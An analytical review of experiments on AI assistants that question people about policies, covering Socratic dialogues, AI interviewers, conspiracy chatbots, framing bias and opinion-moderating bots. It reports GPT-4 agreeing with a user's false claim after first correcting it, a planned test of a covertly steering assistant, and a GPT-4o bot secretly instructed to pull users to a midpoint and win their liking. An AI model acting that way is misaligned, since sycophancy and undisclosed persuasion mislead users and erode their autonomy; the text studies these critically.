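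The second link is much weaker. It seems plausible because people who feel that they understand an issue tend to have stronger opinions about it. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* repeatedly finds this pattern in attitudes to genetic technologies, among both enthusiasts and opponents. It also finds that extremity is more closely related to how well people feel they understand the subject than to how much they actually know.

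But such a correlation can arise in other ways. Someone who cares a great deal about genetically modified food may read and argue about it and come to feel well informed, in which case the strong opinion produced the confidence. Or some people may mark the ends of rating scales whatever the question. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by lowering people's confidence and seeing whether their opinions become less extreme. Asking people to explain a policy does lower their confidence, but in the larger experiments their opinions have mostly stayed the same or, in Hong Kong, become more extreme.

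A small effect could still exist, perhaps only for policies that people judge by their results. Sloman and Vives's two successes, with student debt and medicines, are the best reason to keep looking for one. To settle this, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they base their opinions on, predict from the answers whose opinions will change, and recruit enough participants to detect a shift of about a tenth of a point. They would also have to keep reluctant participants from dropping out.

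Until somebody does that, the supporter of cap and trade who lost some confidence but kept her opinion is a fair example of the usual outcome. People who ask such questions to change minds will usually be wrong if they take an admission of ignorance as a sign that a mind has changed.

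## AI assistants that question people about their views

Most of the experiments on explaining policies collected answers in a text box on a web page, which accepts any answer, even one that doesn't explain a mechanism. An AI assistant can respond to the answer. If someone writes that carbon permits "make companies behave better", the assistant can ask how, and then ask about any step the reply skips. It can also use plainer words with someone who has never heard of a permit and ask harder questions of someone who trades them for a living.

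People give longer answers and more reasons for their views when an AI asks follow-up questions. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 people in the United States about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. Some people only rated the policies. Others also gave their reasons, either in a fixed text box or to an AI interviewer. The interviewer was told to ask for detail when an answer was vague and to stop after three follow-up questions, though it did not always stop there. People who talked to the interviewer wrote 70 more words about immigration and 57 more about tariffs than people who used the box, making their answers more than twice as long, and gave about 0.7 more reasons per issue.

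Each interview used less than a cent's worth of computing, while each participant received $3. Human interviewers could ask the same questions, but interviewing thousands of people would cost more. The interviews took participants much longer for the same pay, but their satisfaction was at most slightly lower, and the only 10 people who quit did so before the part of the survey that contained the interview. However, the AI interviewer asked for reasons, which are easier to give than mechanisms. If an assistant kept asking for causal steps, many more people might quit, as they did in the text-box experiments on explaining.

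### One round of questioning

Suppose the woman from the earlier example tells an assistant that she strongly supports cap and trade. The assistant should first ask whether she means the general idea or a particular bill. If it guesses wrong, it will spend the conversation on an opinion she does not hold.

Next the assistant asks her to explain part of the mechanism, with a question such as "How does the cap lead a power station to burn less coal?" She answers that permits cost money, so companies pollute less. The assistant then has to compare her answer with a correct account of the mechanism and work out what is missing, which here is how a company chooses between buying permits and cutting its emissions. It could therefore ask what a power station's owner would compare the price of a permit with. The correct answer is the cost of avoiding the emissions that the permit covers, for example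 by burning gas instead of coal. Her reply starts the next round, and the rounds continue until she completes the chain, says that she doesn't know, or wants to stop.

The hardest part for the assistant is finding the gap in a person's explanation. It must understand the policy and distinguish a step the person doesn't know from one they left out because it seemed obvious. It must also decide when to stop, because enough questions can make even an expert on emissions trading run out of answers. How ignorant the person feels at the end therefore depends partly on when the assistant chose to stop.

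An early design from the University of Chicago shows other ways the loop can fail. *Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes an assistant that would ask people what they knew about a topic, what experience they had of it and what they thought. The system would send each message either to a model that asked Socratic questions or to one that supplied facts, then screen the reply for bias, errors and digressions. Before building it, the team tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time, by playing users who were talkative, users who typed fewer than five words, and users who were aggressive or denied everything.

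Both models tended to ask several questions at once, and if the user answered only one, GPT-4 often dropped the rest. GPT-4 also moved on however little the user had said, so it was no better than a text box at catching empty answers. Claude 2 often gave answers when it should have asked questions. When one user insisted on a false claim, GPT-4 corrected it at first but then agreed. That would be especially harmful in a conversation about how a policy works, because the user would leave more confident in a wrong explanation. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so these tests are a poor guide to how often such failures happen now.

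Ji and colleagues also planned two experiments. One would compare how deeply people reflect after talking with the assistant and after only writing a justification. In the other, some people would talk to an assistant instructed to steer them towards one side without making it obvious.

The loop can also fail because the assistant is too helpful. If the woman says she doesn't know what makes the total number of permits fall each year, the assistant can tell her, and she may then overestimate how well she understands the policy. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, found that explanations from a version of ChatGPT increased the illusion of explanatory depth. An assistant could guard against this by asking her to explain the new step in her own words.

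### A chatbot that questioned conspiracy beliefs

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a questioning chatbot on conspiracy beliefs. (These are not the Meyers and colleagues who ran the experiments on zippers and snow.) Street epistemologists ask people how they came to hold their beliefs and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is, instead of arguing with them.

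In an April 2024 survey of 2,036 Americans, most participants rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, including the claims that climate change is a hoax and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hides natural cures for cancer. For each person, the researchers picked one theory that the person had rated 6 or higher, as close to 8 as possible. The person then listed reasons for believing it, listed reservations about it, or spent about five minutes with "Chip", a GPT-4 chatbot. Another group listed reservations about an ordinary claim about food, such as that spicy food helps the metabolism. Everyone then rated their statement again.

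Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no group differed significantly from any other. In an analysis of 1,236 people that adjusted for age, education, gender and race, belief fell 0.06 points more among people who talked to Chip than among those who wrote about food, and 0.30 points more among those who listed their reservations about a conspiracy theory. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbot reduced belief no more than a plain text box did.

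Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens beliefs, including true ones. But their study had no group that simply rated a statement twice, so reflection may not have caused some or all of the fall in ratings. The researchers chose statements that people had rated highly, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time (regression to the mean). Ratings also fell in the copying groups of the Waterloo experiments. If repetition caused most of the fall, that would help explain why ratings fell by similar amounts in all four groups, including among people who had listed reasons for their belief, which usually strengthens an opinion.

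Belief did not fall significantly among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or among those who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second group were the most certain they were right.

Two published conversations show how little Chip followed up. One participant thought that somebody had murdered Jeffrey Epstein, the financier accused of sex trafficking, to protect his associates, and gave as the reason that there had "always been chatter". Chip could have asked the participant to explain how the killers reached Epstein in his cell and hid what they had done. Instead, it went on to the next question in its script, whether the participant had any doubts. In the other conversation, Chip asked for evidence that the FDA was hiding cures, and the participant talked about crime in New York. The participant later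 blamed the government more than the FDA, but Chip's closing summary still named the FDA, and the participant accepted it.

The script also required Chip to highlight, in that summary, the points the person had seemed willing to reconsider. People then returned to the survey and rated their belief again. Someone who has just agreed that they are open to changing their mind may feel they ought to lower their rating a little, even if their belief hasn't changed.

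*Just the facts* gives another reason to doubt that conversation alone changes such beliefs. In its experiment, GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of a conspiracy theory, using one of several versions of the conversation with each person. Nearly every version worked, but GPT-4 had no effect when it had to persuade people without counterevidence. Persuading is different from asking questions, so this is only indirect evidence about Chip, which was not supposed to state any facts.

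### The Stanford experiments

The best evidence that an AI's questions can moderate political opinions comes from *Beyond argumentation*, an October 2025 working paper by José Ramón Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University. It reports two preregistered experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, run on deliberation.io, an open-source website for public consultations. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe the site as a set of modules. An organizer can combine rating scales, votes on comments, charts of other people's answers and an "AI Socratic dialogue", and can write the prompts that guide the AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first US city to adopt the platform, and partners in Ghana have also used it.

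The first experiment was about guns and mental illness. Braley (2025) registered a plan that matches it in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*. Under the plan, 1,500 people, split evenly across five conditions, would debate whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy firearms.

| Condition | What people did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
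| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open questions about their argument; the AI gave no opinions | |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without an AI | Whether any reflection would do |
| Emotion regulation | Talked to an AI about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them | Whether people moderate because they calm down |
| Grammar correction | Had an AI correct the language of what they wrote | Whether contact with an AI is enough |
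| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | Whether the passing of time is enough |

Some participants could also earn a bonus for a thoughtful argument. The registry lists 6 February 2025 as the start of the intervention and 26 February as the registration date, so the experiment may have begun before the researchers filed their plan.

*Beyond argumentation* reports that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction did. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again moderated them, and they also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. In the 2013 donation experiment, by contrast, nobody gave anything to the side they opposed. People moderated their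 positions most on abortion, the issue on which Democrats and Republicans had agreed most at the start.

The people whose views changed most had little confidence at the start, tended to take their cues from political leaders, and had few dealings with the other party. Some, but not all, of the effects lasted a month. Opinions on issues the dialogue did not cover hardly changed. Participants felt as much in control after the Socratic dialogue as after the other tasks.

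A statistically significant effect in experiments of this size may be small. The plan for the second experiment put 2,000 people in each condition, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.09 standard deviations across the whole sample. Among people with extreme positions, who are only part of the sample, the difference would have to be larger for the same chance of detection. Still, these experiments avoid the main weakness of the chatbot study. People with extreme opinions tend to give milder answers when asked again, but this should happen equally in every condition, so it cannot explain why they moderated more after the Socratic dialogue.

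### Why people moderated

In the Stanford study, people became more moderate after answering an AI's questions about a policy. The AI asked them for arguments supporting their position, which is much closer to asking for reasons than to asking for an explanation of how the policy works. Fernbach and colleagues found that listing reasons did not moderate opinions, so the Stanford result supports the 2013 theory less than it first appears to.

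Other details also fit the theory badly. The Socratic dialogue worked best on abortion, one of the issues on which Sloman and Fernbach had said that explaining does not moderate opinions. If people moderate because they discover that they understand less than they thought, the most confident should change the most, but only the least confident changed. In the Waterloo experiments, doubt spread from zippers to sewing machines, while in the Stanford experiments the change was limited to the issue under discussion. This last comparison is loose, because the Waterloo researchers measured confidence and not opinions.

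The paper has a different explanation. The researchers had set out to improve people's arguments, and their plan lists the thoughtfulness of those arguments as its first outcome. But when they analysed the text of the conversations, they found that moderation was associated with more attention to other perspectives, not with better arguments. Someone who supports a strict abortion law and has to say what her argument is based on may start to think about people in situations she had not considered, without learning anything about how the law works.

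It is plausible that considering other points of view softens people's positions, but an analysis of what they wrote cannot establish this. People who were already inclined to soften their position would probably mention other views more often, in which case the mentions would be a sign of the change and not its cause. An experiment that varies how people encounter the other side provides stronger evidence. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people debated a political issue with an AI. Some defended their own side while the AI presented the opposing view, and others had to argue against their own side. Opinion polarization and affective polarization both fell about 0.2 standard deviations more when the AI presented the opposing view. This comparison is from immediately after the debate, and the results depended on how much time had passed.

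So hearing the other side seems to help. But people in that experiment changed less when they had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves, and the Stanford AI left its users to do something similar, because it offered no opinions. Attention to other perspectives may therefore be only part of the explanation.

Austin and colleagues had an AI interviewer ask some people to explain their views on immigration and tariffs, then asked for their positions again later in the survey. Those who had explained their reasons to the interviewer became more extreme than those who had only rated the policies, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a scale from 0 to 3. The fixed box had a similar effect, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These shifts are very small, but they go in the direction that earlier research on reasons would predict, even though the interviewer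 had instructions to find out whether people were open to counterarguments.

Two AIs that asked people for their reasons thus had opposite effects. One possible cause is that the interviewer was meant to record what people thought, while the Socratic AI was meant to make them examine it. Another is that the studies used different comparison groups. Austin and colleagues compared their interviewer with people who gave no reasons. In the Stanford experiments, the people who wrote a reflective paragraph were also asked for reasons, and those who had their grammar corrected were also writing about the issue. If writing made these people more extreme, the Socratic dialogue would look moderating by comparison, as explaining may have done in 2013. That would not so easily explain why the Socratic group also differed from the people who talked about their feelings. The people who waited for two minutes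 would be the best comparison, but *Beyond argumentation* does not include them in its summary of the results.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI that asks people how a policy works, identifies a missing step in their explanation and asks them to supply it. The closest recent study is about general intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 Americans to talk to GPT-4.1 about either intellectual humility or an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. In the humility conversations, the AI asked one short Socratic question at a time for about 12 minutes. People first explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to situations, and finally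 came up with their own examples.

On a seven-point questionnaire, humility rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and by 0.07 in the other group. The difference of 0.19 was just as large two weeks later, and there was no sign that it depended on which party people supported. About 14.5% of the humility group improved by more than measurement error could readily explain, compared with 4.5% of the other group.

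It is unclear how much people really changed. The AI had instructions to promote "openness to opposing viewpoints" and "willingness to revise beliefs based on strong evidence", and people then answered a questionnaire about whether they reconsidered their opinions when they saw new evidence. After 12 minutes on the merits of humility, people know which answer looks better. The effect lasted two weeks, which makes momentary politeness a less likely explanation, but Mahjabin and Baten did not test whether anyone behaved more humbly. The AI also did not ask anyone how a policy works.

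*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with GPT-4 could lower people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but in that study GPT-4 had instructions to weaken or strengthen those views.

The case for an assistant that asks people to explain policies is therefore an inference from separate findings that are hard to combine. The evidence that explaining lowers confidence comes from experiments in which people typed explanations into text boxes, and their opinions mostly stayed the same. The evidence that an AI's questions can moderate opinions comes from conversations about people's arguments. An assistant that asked how policies work might combine the two effects, or it might lower people's confidence without changing their opinions.

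Researchers could test the effect of these assistants by randomly assigning people to an AI that asks how a policy works, the same AI asking why they support or oppose it, a text box where they explain how it works, or a short wait. They would need to record who quits, because an assistant that rejects vague answers may drive away the people it is meant to help. This experiment would also test the 2013 theory more fairly than any so far, since the AI could keep asking until people either described a mechanism or found that they couldn't.

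## What follows once a person's confidence has fallen

The supporter of cap and trade can't say who gets the permits at the start, so she asks the assistant. She is badly placed to judge its reply, because she has just found that she lacks the knowledge to check it. The reply also won't feel like persuasion, since she asked for it. But the assistant chose the question that led her to ask. If it had instead asked how permits affect electricity bills, she would want to know something else and might come away with a different view of the policy.

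Teachers routinely ask pupils to explain something and then supply the answer when they can't. But a pupil can check a bad answer with other teachers, parents or a textbook, while someone talking to an assistant at home may never hear another answer. The risk of manipulation therefore depends largely on how readily people accept an answer after failing to explain something, and on what they take away from an AI's answer.

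### Deferring to experts after a failed explanation

The Waterloo psychologists who later ran the experiments on zippers and snow had already studied the first of these. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) started from an earlier finding that Americans give economists' views on economic questions no more weight than the general public's. They suspected that people overrate their own knowledge and so overlook how much more economists know. If so, people should listen to economists more after failing to explain something.

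Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off, from 1 to 5. They then saw how 100 people had responded to the statement and rated their own agreement again. On trade with China, 41 of the 100 agreed and 59 strongly agreed. The researchers told half the participants that the 100 were professional economists and the other half that they were members of the public. Both groups saw the same numbers, which came from a real panel of economists. In every study but the first, participants did a writing task beforehand.

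The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the 100 answers.

| Study | Writing task | Towards economists | Towards the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (204 people), trade with China | None | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1, gold standard | None | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 2 (399 people) | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 (401 people) | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.34 | 0.11 |
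| 3 | How a city recycles | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 4 (988 people) | How the policy issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Why they hold their opinion | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | How a helicopter takes off | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 5 (649 people) | How the policy issue works | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Copying out a text | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the second, third and fourth studies, people moved significantly further towards economists than towards the public. Whether they had written about economics, recycling or helicopters made no reliable difference, which fits the later finding that doubt spreads from one subject to another. Even the people who gave reasons for their opinion behaved like the rest. Two judges who read the answers found much the same mixture of reasons and mechanisms from people asked "why" as from people asked "how".

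However, none of these three studies had a group that neither explained nor justified anything. The fifth study did, and that group copied out a text instead. People who explained the issue moved 0.17 points further towards economists than towards the public, compared with 0.12 points for people who copied, a difference that was far from significant. The groups were also very uneven (246 people explained and 403 copied), probably because more people quit when they had to explain.

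Meyers and colleagues concluded that the explaining task had not worked in the fifth study, and pooled the data from all five. People who had done one of the other writing tasks then favoured economists significantly more than people who had copied a text or written nothing (p = .002). But most of the people who had done those tasks were in different studies from the comparison group, so they were not randomly assigned between the two groups. When the researchers pooled only the fourth and fifth studies, the difference was not significant (p = .52).

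The pooled averages are also puzzling. The comparison groups moved towards the public by 0.11 and 0.13 points in the first study and by 0.16 in the fifth, yet the pooled figure is 0.21, which is higher than all three. Swapping "economists" and "public" in the first study reproduces the pooled averages almost exactly, so the labels may be reversed in either that study's results or the pooled data. If the mistake is in the pooled data, the comparison groups actually favoured economists by about 0.12 points, compared with 0.18 for everyone else, and little of the effect remains.

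The first study is only weak evidence that people normally ignore expertise. On the gold standard, people who had written nothing moved 0.18 points further towards economists than towards the public, a gap about as large as in the later studies. The first study had too few participants (204) for a gap that size to be statistically significant. It remains plausible that failing to explain something makes people defer more to experts, but these studies do not establish it.

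### When deference helps

Suppose that it does. Whether this is an improvement depends on the adviser. The 100 answers about trade with China average 4.59. In the second study, people who believed these came from economists moved from 3.17 to 3.50, which is 23% of the way. If w is the share of the distance that a person moves, then

new opinion = old opinion + w × (advice − old opinion)

If the evidence supports an answer of 4.5 to a question about what a policy does, someone who starts at 3.2 is 1.3 points off. Suppose this person is equally willing to listen to either of two advisers, with w at 0.23. An adviser who says 4.6 brings them to about 3.5, and their error falls to 1.0. An adviser who says 1.5 takes them to 2.8, and their error grows to 1.7.

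A higher w is therefore good only if it rises for reliable advisers and not for others. In the experiments, the economists' views were real, so people who moved towards them moved towards informed opinion. But participants saw only a count of answers and a label, with no arguments, and would presumably have moved just as far if the researchers had invented the count. Meyers told PsyPost in *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* that the team had begun testing whether people also become more receptive to experts speaking outside their field, such as a doctor on economics. This would help show whether people who feel ignorant choose their sources more carefully or just follow anyone who seems clever.

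An AI assistant makes that choice harder. People can tell from an economist's title which subject to trust her on, but an assistant answers questions about trade, medicine and zippers with the same fluency, whether it is right or wrong. Nobody in the Waterloo studies took advice from an AI, so we don't know how far the results apply to AI advice. A good test would have an assistant give people a subtly wrong explanation of a policy, and compare how many notice the error in two groups: those who had just failed to explain the policy themselves and those who had done something else.

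### What people learn from an AI's explanation

An explanation from an AI can leave people overrating what they have learned. The experiment with 102 students in *Overconfidence without Understanding* found this for everyday questions, such as how zippers work, and not for policies. Aslanov and Felmer (2025) describe what is evidently the same experiment in a conference abstract, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*. One group asked a customized ChatGPT four questions and received texts that the researchers had generated in advance. A second group read the same texts without knowing where they came from, and a third received nothing. All three groups predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

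Ratings fell 0.54 points more in the ChatGPT group than among people who read the same texts, and 0.90 points more than among those who received nothing. The ChatGPT group also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the readers. Since the texts were identical, either asking for them or knowing that they came from ChatGPT must have caused the difference. Students in the ChatGPT group may have read less carefully because they felt the answer was always available, though the experiment didn't test this.

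A larger fall does not necessarily mean that the ChatGPT group began with more confidence. They may have predicted the same quality as the readers, then written worse explanations and noticed. In either case, they learned that they had overestimated themselves only because the researchers made them write an explanation. Someone who reads an assistant's explanation of carbon permits and then closes the window does not find this out, because they never try to write their own.

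Changes in confidence also didn't match changes in knowledge in political conversations. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The topics were political parties' policies on issues such as crime, unemployment and air quality. The chatbot was instructed to explain one idea at a time from a set of news articles and then ask two open questions. Participants took a knowledge test and rated their confidence before and after.

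People's confidence rose more when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text. People's own writing accounted for part of this link, since those who used more words such as "realize" and "understand" also gained more confidence. Explanation had no such overall link with knowledge. The only significant link with knowledge was indirect, through a measure of how actively people were thinking, and along that path more explanation went with smaller gains. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, in which rich explanations help people learn by engaging them.

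Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge, but only among people whose messages showed more reflection or who felt able to understand politics. People with the least confidence in their political judgement, who may be the most likely to ask an assistant for help, did not reliably learn more in longer conversations.

All these links are correlations. The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot explained, and it may have explained more to people who were already struggling. They also inferred reflection by counting words, and a person can type "I understand" without understanding. So the study shows that confidence is a poor guide to what people have learned from an assistant, but it does not show what causes confidence or learning.

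### A randomized comparison with internet search

The best evidence in favour of letting an assistant answer comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice. They then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. The two subjects each person did not research served as a comparison.

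Researching a subject made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount whichever tool they used. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, compared with an effect of 0.26 for researching a subject at all. But the plausible values for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, a wider range than the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so either tool could still have a small advantage. People using chatbots also finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

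In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably affected what people ended up believing. This is reassuring for people who bring a factual question and spend several minutes on it. But the sessions were short, the models could not search the web, and the researchers did not first make participants feel ignorant.

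The result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people agreed with true statements, which people can do without being able to explain them. A person may correctly agree that a cap limits total emissions without knowing how permits are traded. Studies that test deeper knowledge find worse results for AI. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, who learned about a topic from an AI's summary or from ordinary web links and then wrote advice about it. Even when both groups had the same core facts, those who had read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, which other people were less likely to adopt.

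An AI's answer can correct what people believe while leaving them with little understanding of why the corrected belief is true. Someone who has just failed to explain how a policy works needs that understanding more than the correction.

### Accurate answers that move opinions

An explanation can influence opinions even when its facts are right. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events: a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create departments of ethnic studies. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and some read one that GPT-4o had written when told to act as a historian and teacher. Others read versions that the researchers had made GPT-4o slant in a liberal or conservative direction. All the AI accounts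 were factually accurate. The researchers then asked people for their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary account, which was written without a request for a slant. It was 3.67 after the deliberately liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. The 0.10 difference between Wikipedia and the ordinary account is small (0.14 standard deviations) and was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test that, since each person read two summaries once.

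The Yale study also had no group that read nothing, so it shows that the two sources led to different opinions, not that Wikipedia left people's opinions unchanged. An explanation of cap and trade, like an account of a strike, has to begin somewhere and leave things out. If the woman asks who gets the permits, an assistant could start with governments that gave them to polluters for free, or with governments that sold them and spent the money on the public. Both answers can be true, but they may leave her with different feelings about the policy. Participants in the study read prepared texts and did not question a chatbot, so it is unclear whether people who have just asked for an answer are more open to such framing.

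Learning about a subject can change a person's mind whatever the source, so a change of opinion is not always a sign of undue influence. In the British experiment, people who researched a subject moved towards progressive views on it, and those who used a search engine moved as far as those who used a chatbot.

### Three ways to continue the conversation

The assistant could ask and then stop, leaving the woman with her unanswered question. Going by the evidence, she will be a little less confident but hold much the same opinion. In the Waterloo studies, the extremity of people's opinions, measured from 0 to 2, fell by 0.05 points or less after the writing tasks. In the fifth study it did not fall overall, and explaining had no more effect than copying.

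If the assistant stops once a person's confidence has fallen, it avoids choosing their answer but also teaches them nothing. And if failing to explain a policy does make people defer to others, they may be swayed by whatever they hear next, whether from a friend who knows about energy or from a campaign advertisement. Researchers have usually ended their experiments minutes after the explanation, so they do not know how many people later look up what they could not explain, or where they look.

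Most people would want the assistant to explain the policy after asking them to try, and the British experiment suggests that they would then have more accurate beliefs. Their confidence would probably recover too, possibly by more than their understanding had improved, and the way the assistant framed its answer might nudge their opinion. No experiment has tested whether failing to explain the policy first makes these problems better or worse. A person who knows which step she is missing may read the explanation closely to find it, or she may be so relieved to get an answer that she accepts all of it.

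The assistant could guard against false confidence by asking her to restate the step and to apply it to a new case, such as a company that closes its factory and sells its leftover permits. Indirect evidence suggests that a tutor's design matters. In experiments with 175 university students and 234 high school students, the University of Copenhagen (2025) found that students learned more from ChatTutor, an AI built for teaching, than from ordinary ChatGPT. This does not show that a second explanation would account for the difference, or that the result would hold for politics.

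After asking people to explain a policy, an assistant could point them to several sources, such as an official guide, a supportive economist and a critic. This would make them less reliant on one account, and the experiments on AI summaries suggest that they would learn more deeply by piecing the sources together. But it may be hard to get people to read them. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that when about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that offered links, only about one in four opened any.

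Those people already had a summary, so they had little reason to click. Links offered instead of an answer might get more clicks, especially from someone who has just discovered what she wants to know, but she might switch to another assistant that simply answers her question. An assistant that offers links would also still choose which sources she sees, and three articles that all assume carbon pricing works would give her only one point of view.

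An assistant could combine these approaches by explaining only the missing step, saying which parts of it experts dispute, asking the user to restate the step in her own words, and then offering sources on the dispute. This seems the most promising design, but nobody appears to have compared it with the simpler ones. It also requires the most work from the user, and many people in the earlier experiments quit when they had to write a single explanation.

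## AI systems instructed to make opinions more moderate

An assistant that explains the missing step in someone's account of cap and trade can do its job whatever opinion that person ends up with. Other researchers have had chatbots try to move people's opinions toward a chosen position, using *system instructions*, which are text that an operator gives an AI model before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A sentence or two in these instructions can turn an assistant with no preferred answer, like the one in the Stanford experiments, into one that tries to move both supporters and opponents to the middle of a rating scale.

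### A chatbot that aimed for the midpoint

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes the clearest case. Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, asked Americans in December 2024 what the next US administration should do about aid to Ukraine. Answers ran from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep the current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose 4. The other 811 could talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o for six minutes and then answered the question again.

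One version had instructions to bring people to 4. If people refused to move that far, it was to try to move them from 7 to 6 or from 1 to 2. The model received each person's first answer and two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for raising low answers and one for lowering high ones. A person who wanted less aid might hear "We don't pay all that much", because the aid came to about 0.35% of US GDP. A person who wanted more might hear "We pay a lot", because it came to about $175 billion. Both lists included moral arguments. The first included a duty to help Ukrainians who had fled or been injured, and the second a duty to end the dying through negotiation.

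The bot also had instructions to use friendly, everyday language and to make participants like it ("They must like you after this interaction and want to keep talking"). It was to end the conversation only when it knew that the person would choose 4.

Participants knew that they would have a political conversation with an AI. Walter's account of the experiment does not mention telling them that the AI would try to change their opinion. They could probably have worked this out, since the bot had instructions to say openly that it thought the moderate position was best and to argue for it. But they could not have known that it would have argued the opposite to someone on the other side, or that its friendliness was planned.

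Walter calls the second version of the bot neutral, but it was instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. The experiment compares a bot that pulled people towards moderate opinions with one that encouraged them to keep the opinions they had. People often give milder answers when researchers simply ask them the same question twice, and a bot that validates their first answer may prevent this. If so, the comparison makes the moderating bot look somewhat more effective than it was.

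Still, the difference was large for this kind of research. About 33% of people who talked to the moderating bot moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% with the validating bot. Average extremity, measured from 0 to 3, fell by 0.39 points more with the moderating bot. That is three times the 0.13-point drop Fernbach and colleagues found when people explained policies. The larger effect may be partly because Walter left out people at the midpoint, who could only have become more extreme.

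Even so, 62% of the people who talked to the moderating bot gave the same answer as before. The distance between the average liberal and the average conservative in that group shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58, so most of their disagreement remained. In the abstract, Walter reports that polarization fell by about 20 percentage points. This probably means 20% of people's starting distance from the midpoint, because the reduction of 0.39 points is only 13% of the full range.

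Some of the change lasted. About a month later, Walter invited the same people to a survey that looked unrelated, with a different researcher's name and a new design. Of those invited, 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. People who had only wanted to please the researcher would have had little reason to keep their new answer in a survey they thought was unrelated. Walter found no significant effect on behaviour, such as copying a message to send to a member of Congress, but very few people in either group did this.

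### The same arguments without a chatbot

In August 2025 Walter ran a second experiment, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year, to compare the bot with other ways of delivering the same arguments. Some people talked to a moderating bot. Others talked to a person from the opposite side of the issue, who had instructions to move them towards the middle without lying or revealing this goal. The persuader would earn a dollar for changing their opinion. The rest read the list of arguments available to the human persuaders, five in favour of immigration and five in favour of reducing it.

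| What people did | Number of people | Change in average extremity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the bot | 287 | −0.14 | .016 |
| Talked to a human persuader | 283 | −0.10 | .143 |
| Read the list | 277 | −0.24 | < .001 |

Walter says in the abstract that all three methods reduced polarization, but the drop among people who talked to a human was not significant. Everyone in this experiment received arguments, so it's unclear how much ratings would have fallen without them. Simple comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. In an analysis that adjusted for people's starting positions and backgrounds, those who read the list moderated their opinions slightly more than either group that had a conversation, with p-values just under .05.

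This result weakens the case for moderating bots. People who read the list could weigh the arguments for both sides without anyone choosing which ones they heard, and their opinions moderated at least as much as those of people who talked to the bot. People enjoyed the bot more and felt it addressed their concerns better, but neither feeling predicted a larger change of opinion once Walter accounted for learning and trust.

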